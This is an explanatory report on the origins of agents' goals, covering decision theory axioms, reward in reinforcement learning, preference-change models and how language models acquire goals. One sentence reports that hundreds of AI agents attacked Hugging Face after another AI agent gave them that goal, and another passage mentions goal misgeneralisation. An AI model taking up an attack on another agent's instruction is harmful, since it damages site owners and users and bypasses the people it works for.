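# Where an Agent's Goals Come From

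## What it means to ask where a goal comes from

A goal is an outcome, or a kind of action, that an agent organises its choices to bring about. People have goals, animals appear to have them, and engineers now build computer systems whose behaviour is hard to describe without them. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists all study how agents come by their goals, and their answers differ a good deal. An ordinary example raises most of the issues. A girl of seven practises the piano because her parents praise her when she does. At twenty-five she lives alone and plays most evenings, with nobody listening, because she wants to.

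At seven, she practises to get praise, so practising is an instrumental goal, one she pursues because it helps her get something else. By twenty-five she plays for its own sake, which makes playing an ultimate goal (writers on AI often say "terminal goal"). A rough way to tell the two apart is to keep asking why. In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) lists survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment as desires that normally end the questions, since nobody needs a further motive for wanting comfort. "Because I like playing" ends them too. "Because Mum is pleased" may or may not, as a child can want approval for itself or for the treats that tend to follow it.

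A given goal is one that the agent has before it learns anything, because evolution or a designer put it there. An acquired goal comes later, through learning, training, culture or reasoning. The pianist's goal of playing Schubert is acquired, since no newborn has it. Her earlier wish for praise is harder to classify, because infants may be born wanting approval or may learn to want it from the food and warmth that come with it. Acquired goals that are merely instrumental are fairly easy to explain, since an agent will start to pursue something when it discovers that doing so leads to what it already wants. It is harder to explain how an acquired goal can be ultimate.

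Psychologists who study music lessons place praise and love of playing towards opposite ends of a scale of motives. Comeau, Huta and colleagues (2019) built a questionnaire for that scale with 337 pairs of children and parents; 257 of the children were learning the piano and the rest the violin. In the children's answers, motives close together on the scale correlated more strongly than distant ones, which suggests shades between the extremes. A questionnaire that sorts motives cannot show one turning into another. *Harmony in Progress* (2024) comes closer, with a pianist's account of how her own motivation moved from parents, teachers and peers to something intrinsic. That is one person's memory, and it leaves open whether she liked playing all along and other people only got her to play. People also often can't report their own goals reliably. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI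 Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes human goals as hierarchical, partly latent and always changing, and someone with a latent goal may be unable to state it.

### Cause, mechanism and justification

Someone who asks where the pianist's goal comes from may want to know its cause, such as the praise, the lessons, or perhaps an inborn liking for patterned sound. They may instead want to know the mechanism, meaning whatever in her now carries the goal and leads her to play tonight. That could be a habit, an expectation of pleasure, or a picture of herself as a musician. Or they may want a justification, which would address whether playing is worth her evenings.

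These are easy to confuse, and an answer to one is usually a poor answer to the others. Dennett considers how a behaviourist in the tradition of B. F. Skinner would explain a man's wanting ice cream: eating it has been rewarding in the past, so he now tends to do things that get him ice cream. Dennett replies that even if this is entirely true, it explains very little about how the machinery inside the man regulates the tendency. Similarly, he thinks the claim that evolution designed people to want what they ought to want is true but "strikingly uninformative" about how their brains manage it. Whether a goal is justified is a separate question too. The pianist began playing for praise, but that is no reason for or against playing as a way to spend an evening.

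The rest of this report is mainly about what causes an agent's goals and by what mechanism. It discusses justification where someone holds that seeing a good reason for a goal itself produces the goal.

### Preferences and utility

Much of the formal vocabulary for goals comes from theories of choice, which have done little to explain how goals originate. Dietrich and List (2013) observe in *Where do preferences come from?* that rational choice theory usually takes an agent's preferences as fixed from outside. In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock finds the same gap in AI research on planning, which he describes as mostly "mute on the source of the values".

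A preference is a comparison that belongs to an agent: she prefers piano to television. A utility function is a set of numbers that represents such preferences, with a higher number for whatever she prefers. If she prefers piano to television and television to homework, then 3, 2 and 1 will do, and so will 50, 7 and 0, because only the order matters. To capture how much she prefers one thing to another, theorists add gambles. Suppose she is indifferent between television for certain and a coin toss between piano and homework. Then television lies halfway between them:

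u(television) = ½ u(piano) + ½ u(homework)

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over gambles yield a scale of this kind if they satisfy certain axioms. Only the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The word "utility" still misleads people because its meaning has changed. Economists once used it to mean a quantity of pleasure, and explained preferences as the pursuit of that quantity. Theorists now start with preferences and construct utility numbers to reflect them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts. Saying that the pianist plays because playing has high utility for her therefore only repeats that she prefers it. The numbers can also hide how she has changed. She may rank piano, television and homework the same way at seven and at twenty-five, and the difference appears only with more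 specific options, such as playing with nobody there to hear.

Pollock argues that an agent could hardly store a complete preference ranking, because every combination of circumstances that matters would need its own place. Storing a number for each simple feature and adding the numbers up takes far less storage, even with separate entries for exceptions. His example of an exception is vanilla ice cream, which loses much of its value right after a dill pickle. For an agent to which 150 features matter, Pollock estimates about 300 stored numbers, compared with 2^300 ranked items. The exact figures depend on how one counts features, but the ranking grows exponentially with the number of features, while the number of stored values grows roughly in proportion to it. Because the argument is about which way of storing values would be efficient, it bears on mechanism but doesn't explain how the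 numbers got there.

### Reward, policies and language models

Reinforcement learning is the standard technical account of learning from consequences. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a loop. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation and takes an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and finds itself in a new situation. The agent's policy is the rule that turns situations into actions. Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) represents it as π(a | h), the probability of taking action a given h, the history of everything the agent has seen and done. Learning means changing the policy in response to the rewards.

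Sutton and Barto write in *Reinforcement Learning* that the agent's goal is, "roughly", to get as much reward as it can over the long run. The qualification matters because the learning algorithm uses reward to adjust the policy, but the definition of the loop does not settle whether the finished policy aims at reward, at something that accompanied reward during training, or at nothing in particular. Levine notes that trained agents often do not adopt the reward as their own goal, especially in environments unlike those they were trained in. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when such an agent stays competent but pursues something its designers did not intend.

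Language models complicate the question of where a goal comes from because they learn in stages. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable settings. It begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict what comes next in books, articles, computer code and online conversations. Researchers call the result a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that predicting a story means keeping track of what its characters want. In its example, a woman asks an ex-colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and continuing the story well requires understanding what each of them wants. The paper uses the word "persona" for a character that the model has learned to simulate.

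Post-training covers the later stages, which turn the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its parameters until the Assistant's replies suit them. According to Levine, recent pipelines add both training meant to shape the model's character and reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding tasks with checkable answers. A language model is thus trained on text that expresses other people's goals before it is trained with reward, and it could acquire goals from either.

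Agents also get goals from instructions, at least for the length of a task. According to Levine, in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents set about hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, after another AI agent gave them that goal. The instruction explains why they attacked that site, but not what in their training made them ready to take up such a goal.

### Represented goals and ascribed goals

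When we say that an agent has a goal, we may mean that something inside it represents an outcome and helps steer its actions toward that outcome. This is called a represented goal. We may also mean only that an observer can predict the agent well by assuming it has the goal, in which case the goal is called an ascribed goal.

Dennett calls the observer's method the intentional stance. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants given its beliefs. The method works on people, most mammals and chess computers, and to some extent on thermostats. Dennett admits that one could even describe the lectern in his lecture room as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world, but the description doesn't help predict anything, because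 everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put. He holds that being an agent with beliefs and desires is simply being reliably predictable in this way, and that whether the predictions succeed is an objective fact. He treats the claim that the brain also contains an inner structure matching this pattern of beliefs and desires as a further hypothesis, probably right in some version but far from certain.

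Levine has a test of how much it is worth to ascribe a goal to a system. Suppose someone rewires a thermostat so that it switches on a cooling unit instead of the heating. Each fall in temperature then turns on more cooling, so the room keeps getting colder. The goal of a warm room depended on the wiring around the thermostat. An agent that kept succeeding after changes of this kind would need some internal model of what causes what.

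Without further assumptions, behaviour also cannot separate an agent's goal from the beliefs that go with it. Levine describes a dangerous pizza drone that sets its delivery down in traffic because its map mislabels the highway. A drone with a perfect map and a wish to cause accidents would do the same. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use the example of a mouse in a maze. The mouse heads for the cheese, but it might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such measures show only how well a formal model fits the system. Dennett would disagree. He grants that two interpretations may sometimes do equally well, but thinks that for creatures as complex as human beings, the chance of a tie between radically different interpretations is negligible in practice.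 Such ties do occur for a mouse in a small maze or an AI agent on a narrow test, until someone changes the situation, for example by swapping the cheese for grain.

Another way to break a tie is to examine the agent's internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes to a goal square. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified what a square contained about 70% of the time, and its guess at the goal's position was on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe recovered, so many errors look like competent pursuit of the goal using an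 inaccurate map. Probes could also predict the model's next move from its activity after it had reasoned, with 66% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing.

None of this quite amounts to finding the goal. When the researchers altered the activity that the probes read in a single layer, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all layers at once. A map with the goal marked on it is also a belief about where something is, and an agent could hold that belief without wanting to go there.

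In the same experiments, the model always fetched the key first when a locked door blocked the way, so getting the key was an instrumental goal. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked the key up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training to link keys with progress in games. If so, its tendency to go for the key came from training, even though the prompt gave it the goal of reaching the square.

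The questions researchers can ask about a goal's origin depend on whether the agent represents the goal or an observer merely ascribes it. If the agent represents the goal, researchers can look for when it appeared during learning and what experience produced it, then check their account by altering the goal and watching what the agent does. If an observer merely ascribes the goal, researchers must instead explain how a pattern of behaviour arose. The pattern may come from a piece of wiring or several separate habits, with no moment at which a goal came into being. If two ascriptions fit the behaviour equally well, there is not yet any fact about which goal needs explaining. In the pianist's case, if the goal is represented, researchers could ask when her brain came to value playing apart from praise. If it is merely ascribed, they could ask how her pattern of practising outlasted the praise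 that started it.

### Six views

Six views on the origin of ultimate goals run through the literature.

- A theory of choice should take ultimate goals as given and concern itself with how well an agent serves them.
- Ultimate goals come from needs and rewards built into the agent, such as the need for food or warmth, and learning attaches other things to these.
- Reward builds goals without being the goal, because it strengthens whatever in the agent led to it.
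- Goals are whatever survived selection, since evolution and training both discard the variants whose goals made them do badly.
- Language models take their goals from the characters in the text they learned to predict, and post-training brings out and refines one of those characters.
- Reasoning can produce new ultimate goals, and does more than find means to the goals an agent already has.

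## The view that a theory of choice should take goals as given

Many philosophers and economists hold that a theory of rational choice should take an agent's ultimate goals as given and ask only how well the agent serves them. The classic source is David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume wrote, in a passage that Dietrich and List quote, that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He thought that a passion, his term for a desire or emotion, could be unreasonable only if it rested on a false judgement, and that even then the fault lay in the judgement. The pianist's teacher can correct her if she practises Brahms because she mistakenly thinks her examiner has set it, but on Hume's view she makes no mistake if she simply wants to play Brahms.

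On this account, reason discovers facts and means, and something else supplies the ends, but Kant thought reason could also judge the ends. Modern theorists keep Hume's division, though they may ask more of an agent than he did. Hume saw nothing irrational in preferring a lesser good to a greater one, and Dietrich and List mention scholars who doubt that he required even the consistency that economists now require.

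### The axioms and what they leave open

Decision theory originally assumed a particular goal. In 1654 Blaise Pascal wrote to Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game, and valued each player's position at its average payout. As Buchak recounts in *Decision Theory*, this rule soon ran into problems, partly because a dollar matters more to a poor gambler than to a rich one. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed instead that people should maximise the average of the logarithm of their wealth. On his formula, an even chance of ending up with $50 or $150 is worth about $87 for certain.

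Bernoulli used the same utility formula for everyone, and it covered only money. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern let each agent have her own utility function, which was derived from her preferences between gambles and could cover outcomes of any kind. Buchak describes an agent's values under this approach as "up to her".

Their theorem requires preferences to satisfy four axioms, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*:

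- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if she ranks A above B and B above C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

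The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a stamp collector. She prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. If she starts with A, a dealer can sell her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She then has her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades without knowing why she likes stamps.

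Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, in the sense that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. For a gamble that gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the average is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Say the adult pianist ranks an evening at the piano (A) above a film (B), and a film above ironing (C). She is indifferent between the film for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the piano and a 30% chance of ironing. Because the zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Then

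u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

This number predicts choices she has not yet made. She should give up the film for an 80% chance of the piano, which has an average utility of 0.8, but not for a 60% chance.

A man whose ranking is the reverse of hers loves ironing and dislikes the piano. His utilities are 1 minus hers: 0 for the piano, 0.3 for the film and 1 for ironing. He is indifferent between the film and the same gamble, since 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. He satisfies every axiom that she does, because reversing a ranking still leaves every pair compared and creates no cycles. If mixing in a third outcome never changes her ranking of two others, it never changes his either, and the break-even points stay the same.

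Whatever numbers we assign to any list of outcomes, an agent that always prefers the gamble with the higher average will satisfy the axioms. The axioms therefore can't select a goal or explain why one person wants to play and another wants to iron. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a paper on decision processes, introduces the theorem with the condition that "the player supplies their preferences".

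### The same result for reward

Reinforcement learning might seem to do better, since reward comes from outside the agent and changes it. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals this is true of. They treat a goal as a preference over sequences of observations and actions, which they call histories.

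The four axioms already give every history a utility. One could then define the reward for a step as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. The trouble is that computing such a reward may require a complete memory of the past. A reward that depends only on the latest step needs a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step t in front of two histories, and the strength of the preference between them must shrink by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward function r for which

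u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where h is the rest of the history.

Suppose a cleaning robot's reward is 1 for cleaning a square and 0 for idling, with γ equal to ½ throughout. Cleaning and then idling has a utility of 1 + ½ × 0 = 1, while idling and then cleaning has a utility of 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, so cleaning first is preferred. If the ranking of every history is reversed, the reward for cleaning becomes −1, the two utilities become −1 and −½, and cleaning later is preferred. The fifth axiom still holds, because it states an indifference, and reversing a ranking preserves indifference. Adding the fifth axiom to the other four therefore does not further constrain the content of a goal.

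The result also derives the reward from the goal, and Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing the reward from a preference ranking. The ranking may belong to the agent or to a designer who wants a separate agent to pursue it, but either way it exists before the reward. If it belongs to the designer, the theorem guarantees a reward that expresses what the designer wants, but it does not establish what a system trained on that reward will come to want. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that in some environments there are tasks that no reward of this kind can express, and it too leaves the effect of reward on the learning process to future work.

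The axioms do exclude some goals, but because of how those goals are structured. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the five-axiom theorem and argue that living things break its conditions. One of their examples is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a limit. Suppose the limit is 5%. A distant field offers 10 units of food at 8% risk, a nearby one offers 3 units at 4%, and the burrow offers nothing at no risk. The animal prefers the nearby field because the distant one exceeds the limit. But if a coin flip determines each day whether the animal forages or stays in the burrow, the distant field averages 5 units at 4% risk and the nearby field 1.5 units at 2%, so the animal prefers the distant field. Mixing both options with the burrow has reversed its preference, which the independence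 axiom forbids.

That is a good reason to doubt that a single reward can represent every biological goal. It does not explain where goals come from, since a strict limit on any other quantity would break the axiom in the same way. Hamidi and Deacon address the origin of reward functions separately. They answer that an engineer provides them in AI research, while theorists in biology ultimately credit evolution.

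### Holding tastes fixed

If a consistent agent can want anything, an economist needs some other basis for saying what people want. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that everyone wants much the same things and always has. The title means "there is no disputing about tastes." On the usual interpretation, an economic explanation stops when it reaches a difference in tastes, and the economist leaves the rest to psychologists or anthropologists. Stigler and Becker instead thought that one should not argue over tastes because, like the Rocky Mountains, they will still be there next year and are the same for everybody.

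Stigler and Becker distinguished the goods people buy from the "commodities" they ultimately want. In their model, people use goods, time and skill to produce commodities, and only commodities enter the utility function. One commodity is music appreciation. How much of it a person gets from an hour of music depends on her "music capital", the skill she has built up through earlier exposure and education.

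Suppose an hour of the pianist's time is worth $20 to her. At first an hour of music yields one unit of appreciation, so a unit costs her $20. Years later an hour yields four units, so a unit costs her $5. She now consumes more music appreciation because it costs less, just as people buy more strawberries when the price falls in June, and her tastes have not changed. A young listener has an extra incentive to listen, because each hour spent now makes later hours yield more appreciation.

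By contrast, heroin in Stigler and Becker's model produces euphoria but reduces the user's capacity for it, so each unit of euphoria costs more over time. If demand for euphoria is sufficiently insensitive to price, the user takes more heroin while getting less euphoria. With fashion, the commodity is social distinction. One person's gain in distinction is largely another's loss, so people have to spend more to keep up when those around them become richer. Stigler and Becker therefore expect attention to fashion to be greater in rich countries than in poor ones, even if tastes are identical.

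As a rule for research, this has merit, because "her tastes changed" fits any behaviour, whereas explanations in terms of prices and incomes have checkable consequences. According to the model, for instance, a tax should reduce the use of a harmfully addictive good only a little and that of a beneficially addictive good a lot. Stigler and Becker also admit that their hypothesis cannot be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by the explanations it yields.

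The model is less convincing as an account of what goes on in people. Nobody observes a unit of euphoria or its price, so the modeller can largely choose them to fit the behaviour. Heroin also acts directly on the brain, and if desires are brain states, it would be surprising if years of use changed only the price of satisfying them. The model can account for the pianist's growing enjoyment of music only by supposing that she, like everybody else, wanted music appreciation all along, and Stigler and Becker do not say how people came to share these wants. In their conclusion they write that they would welcome an explanation, from economics or elsewhere, of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

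### Why the origin stays unexplained

Three arguments suggest that this gap is more than an oversight, and that no theory which only connects choices to goals could fill it.

One claim is that utility numbers only restate preferences the agent already has, and so can't have produced them. Whether this is right depends on what utility is. Buchak distinguishes theorists who think preferences define utility from those who think preferences merely reveal it. On the second view, utility might be a real quantity in the pianist's mind, such as the strength of a desire, which causes her to prefer one evening to another. Utility would then explain her preference, but not how she came to have a desire of that strength. The theorem would only give us a way to measure it.

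Another argument for taking goals as given is that choosing every goal would lead to a regress. To choose between a life of music and a life of medicine, the pianist needs some standard of comparison, such as how much she would enjoy each or how much good she would do. Caring about meeting that standard is already a goal. If she chose that goal too, she must have used a further standard, and so on. The chain can't go on forever in a finite mind, and if it ran in a circle, she would be choosing music for the sake of enjoyment and enjoyment for the sake of music. So she must have at least one goal that she didn't choose.

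If Hume is right about reason, the regress shows that a chain of choices has to start from a goal that came from something other than choice. Choice may still lead to a new ultimate goal. A lonely man might join a choir to meet people and find two years later that he sings for the love of it. He chose the choir for company, and his love of singing grew out of being in it. The argument assumes that every standard for choosing is a goal. Someone who agrees with Kant will say that reason itself can supply a standard, in which case the chain might end with something other than a desire. People could also pick a goal with no standard at all, by tossing a coin, although one would then have to explain why they kept to the result.

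The last argument concerns stability. Imagine that the pianist could take a pill that would replace her love of playing with a love of golf. She has to judge the pill by what she cares about now. If she takes it, she will spend her evenings on the golf course, and by her present lights those evenings are worth little. In symbols, let u be her present utility function and v the one the pill would give her, and let a(u) and a(v) be what she would do with each. Since a(u) is by definition the best available action according to u,

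u(a(u)) ≥ u(a(v))

If the pill changes only what she chooses, she can't gain by taking it, and she loses if golf takes up time she would have spent playing. Such a model predicts that agents keep their ultimate goals, so it doesn't explain how they acquire new ones, which was the original puzzle.

The inequality holds only if changing a goal has no effect except through the agent's later choices, which is often false. If a pill made the pianist enjoy scales for their own sake, she would practise more and play Schubert better, so she has good reason to take it and acquire a new ultimate goal. If an orchestra hired only players who sincerely love modern music, she would have a reason to come to love it. People also have goals about their goals. For example, a smoker may wish not to want cigarettes.

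More importantly, the stability argument applies only to changes that an agent foresees and could refuse. Nobody asked the seven-year-old girl whether she wanted to become someone who plays for its own sake. A reinforcement learning algorithm likewise changes an agent's policy without checking whether the agent would accept the change. Agents probably acquire most of their goals this way, so although the argument describes deliberate changes fairly well, it is a poor guide to other changes.

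### Models in which preferences change

The standard theory does allow one sort of change, in which new beliefs alter a preference between actions. In an example that Buchak takes from the statistician Leonard Savage, a cook has to decide whether to break a sixth egg, which might be rotten, into an omelette. Let a six-egg omelette be worth 10 to her, a five-egg omelette 8 and a ruined one 0. If she thinks the egg is 90% likely to be good, breaking it has an expected utility of 9, so she breaks it. If she sniffs it and lowers the probability to 70%, the expected utility falls to 7 and she leaves it out. She now prefers the other action, though she still wants the same things from an omelette. Her preferences would change fundamentally if she stopped liking eggs.

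Some economists try to treat every change in preference like the cook's, as the result of new information. Dietrich and List object that this requires too much of the agent. She would need to have considered in advance every outcome that might later move her and given each a probability above zero, because Bayes's rule cannot raise a probability from zero. A person whose preferences changed only through new information would also have no need to protect herself from her future preferences, yet a man fighting alcohol addiction may refuse to enter a bar because he expects to want wine once inside.

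*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* compares three models of how preferences change. The first lets only an agent's information change, the second also lets her prior beliefs change, and the third lets her fundamental desires change too. Such models can describe how the rest of a person's preferences should adjust when a desire changes, but they take the initial change as an input.

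Dietrich and List try to explain where preferences come from. In their model, an agent attends to some properties of the options and ignores others, and a fixed "weighing relation" ranks combinations of properties. Their example is a choice between cakes. The agent ranks sweet and healthy together highest, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. When she attends to both properties, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy. When she attends only to sweetness, she prefers the sweet one. Her preference has reversed without new information or any change in the weighing relation.

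Real cases fit this pattern. After having gallstones, a person may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and stop caring how rich it tastes. Paying people for something may shift their attention from the good they are doing to the money, as Richard Titmuss suggested in his comparison of paid and voluntary blood donation. The model is also testable with an added assumption about attention. For example, if a person can attend to at most three properties, she can sort options into no more than 2³ = 8 levels of preference.

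On this model, the pianist would attend at seven to whether her playing pleases her mother and at twenty-five to how the music sounds. For this shift in attention to explain her change of goal, her weighing relation must already have ranked beautiful sound above its absence when she was seven, though she paid no attention to it then. Her adult goal would then have been present as a disposition that took effect only when her attention shifted. That may be true of her, but it is a substantial assumption, and the model can't provide evidence for it. Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to determine which properties an agent attends to, and they mention how the agent acquires a weighing relation "in the first place" only in a parenthesis. The explanation therefore starts, again, from something very like a preference. In *Reason-Based Rationalization* (2013), Dietrich and List call the corresponding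 ranking of properties a "fundamental preference relation", and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that decision analysts had long treated combinations of properties as the ultimate objects of preference.

Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, take on the stability argument more directly. In their theory people adopt worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences, and a person considering a new worldview may give some weight to how life would look from inside it. In their appendix, Bernheim and colleagues write α for the present worldview, α′ for a possible new one and z(α′) for what the person would do after adopting it. The person chooses α′ to maximise

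(1 − λ) U(α′, z(α′)) + λ U(α, z(α′))

where λ is the weight on the present worldview. A trait that they call mindset flexibility determines the weights.

Suppose the pianist could become an athlete. As a musician she values a life of playing at 6 and a life of running at 2. As an athlete she would value running at 10. Staying a musician scores 6 whatever λ is, and switching scores

10(1 − λ) + 2λ = 10 − 8λ

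If λ is 1, switching scores 2 and she stays as she is, as in the stability argument. If λ is 0, switching scores 10. She becomes an athlete whenever λ is below ½. So an agent can choose a new ultimate goal even when her present goals count against it, which no standard model allows.

The model requires a stronger assumption about utility. It compares a 10 on the athlete's scale with a 6 on the musician's, and such comparisons have no meaning under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem because each scale has an arbitrary unit. If all the athlete's numbers are halved, they represent exactly the same preferences, but running now scores at most 5 and the pianist never switches. The model therefore needs a common scale, perhaps a measure of how satisfied people feel. If that is the scale, the wish to be satisfied looks like the goal behind the choice. The model also starts with a menu of worldviews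 and a value of λ, and both presumably depend a good deal on a person's upbringing.

### Whether a theory of choice needs a theory of origins

A defender of the standard theory can accept nearly all of this and deny that it is a criticism. People use logic to work out what follows from their premises, and nobody faults it for not explaining where the premises came from. Buchak separates three uses of decision theory: to say how people ought to choose, to work out from someone's behaviour what she believes and wants, and to describe how people actually choose. The defence succeeds when the theory is used for advice. If the pianist wants to know whether to give up a safe teaching job for a small chance of a concert career, the calculation is the same whether her love of playing came from her genes or her mother. The defence also works for interpretation, provided that her goals stay the same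 while someone infers them. It works less well for description over long periods, because a model with fixed goals will go wrong when the goals change, and it can't be used to predict when that will happen.

This view is most clearly limited when nobody yet knows what an agent wants. Some writers have hoped to predict how future AI systems will behave by arguing that any system that didn't maximise expected utility would be open to money pumps. Adam Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which Riley Harris has summarised, disputes every step of this argument. Competition does not reliably remove exploitable preferences. For instance, company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. An agent can also avoid a guaranteed loss without satisfying all the axioms of expected utility theory. One that violates continuity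 may pay for any chance of something better, however small, without ever falling into a money pump.

Bales's third point holds even if an AI system does maximise expected utility. Whatever the system is about to do, it maximises a utility function that gives the outcome it expects a positive value and every other outcome zero. Knowing that the system maximises some utility function therefore rules out no behaviour. Predicting what it will do requires knowing which function it maximises, and the obvious way to find out is to look at how developers trained it. But Bales argues that the prediction may then rest entirely on assumptions about training, with the theory of expected utility adding nothing.

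## The view that goals come from built-in needs and rewards

Thirst, hunger and the avoidance of pain are the clearest examples of built-in goals. Many psychologists have long held that evolution gives an animal a few such needs, and that the animal acquires its other goals by learning what helps satisfy them. Engineers often train AI systems in a similar way, except that they specify a reward and the system learns from that.

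The designer of an artificial agent chooses its rewards. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose designer might reward it for reaching its destination quickly and penalise it for breaking traffic laws. A program that learns to play Ms. Pac-Man receives each change in its score as a number, through a channel used only for reward. Animals have no such channel. The taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace reaches the brain as a sensation like any other, and the brain has to work out how good it is. Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox", because the standard theory of learning assumes that the environment provides rewards, but the natural environment provides only sensations.

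On one account, evolution wired certain sensations to reward. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for basic needs such as hunger. The hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, signals these needs to neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. But Juechems and Summerfield doubt that fixed wiring fully explains reward, because the value of a hamburger depends on the state of the person looking at it. It is worth less to someone nervous about an exam than to someone who is just hungry, and less still to a committed vegetarian. This leaves open why evolution would favour one way of computing reward over another, and how reward comes to depend on the agent's condition.

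### The search for an optimal reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the claim that evolution designed reward into a problem a computer can solve. They distinguished reward, the signal an agent learns from moment by moment, from fitness, a score for the agent's whole life that it never learns from directly. In nature, fitness would be something like the number of surviving offspring.

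Their procedure starts with a candidate reward function r. A simulated agent that learns from r goes into an environment drawn at random and lives out its life there, which produces a history h of everything it saw and did. The fitness function F then assigns the history a score, F(h). The researchers repeat this in many environments, average the scores, and do the same for every other candidate. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average:

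r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

Here E is the average over environments and over chance events within a life, and "arg max" means whichever r makes that average largest.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Eating kept hunger away for one step, and fitness rose by one for every step without hunger. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, the agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The corners changed from one life to the next, so each agent had to find the food and water for itself. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps.

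A reward that copied fitness would depend only on whether the agent was hungry. Many rewards did better than the best of that kind, and all of them gave a hungry agent less reward if it was also thirsty. The best reward overall gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a thirst penalty of 0.04. The size of the penalty mattered a lot. When relief from thirst was too rewarding, the agents stayed hydrated but did not eat often enough. The search had, in effect, given the agents a need for water, although the definition of fitness did not include one.

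An agent with unlimited time and an adequate view of its world would not need the thirst penalty, because it could learn from fitness alone that drinking makes eating possible. An agent with a limited life does better if it has a reason to drink from the start and only has to learn where the water is. The reward function therefore captures what is true in all the environments, and the agent learns the details of its own.

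The difference can be large. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes a second foraging experiment, in which a worm lay at the end of one of three corridors. Whenever the agent ate it, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The agent could not see a worm until it stood on the same square, and it planned on the false assumption that its current view contained everything relevant. An agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because it expected food where it had found food before, and it ate about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing things the agent had not done recently, and the agent with that reward ate about 409.

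Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether the agent's limits explain this. They used the same corridors but let the agent see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. No route to food requires looking more than eight steps ahead, and with eight steps of planning, a reward for eating was as good as any other. With no planning, the agent behaved randomly whatever its reward. At depths in between, the added reward for novelty helped, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, make the same point about people. Someone who understood the world perfectly would leave the most descendants by caring only about the number of descendants, but anyone else benefits from caring about eating and sex.

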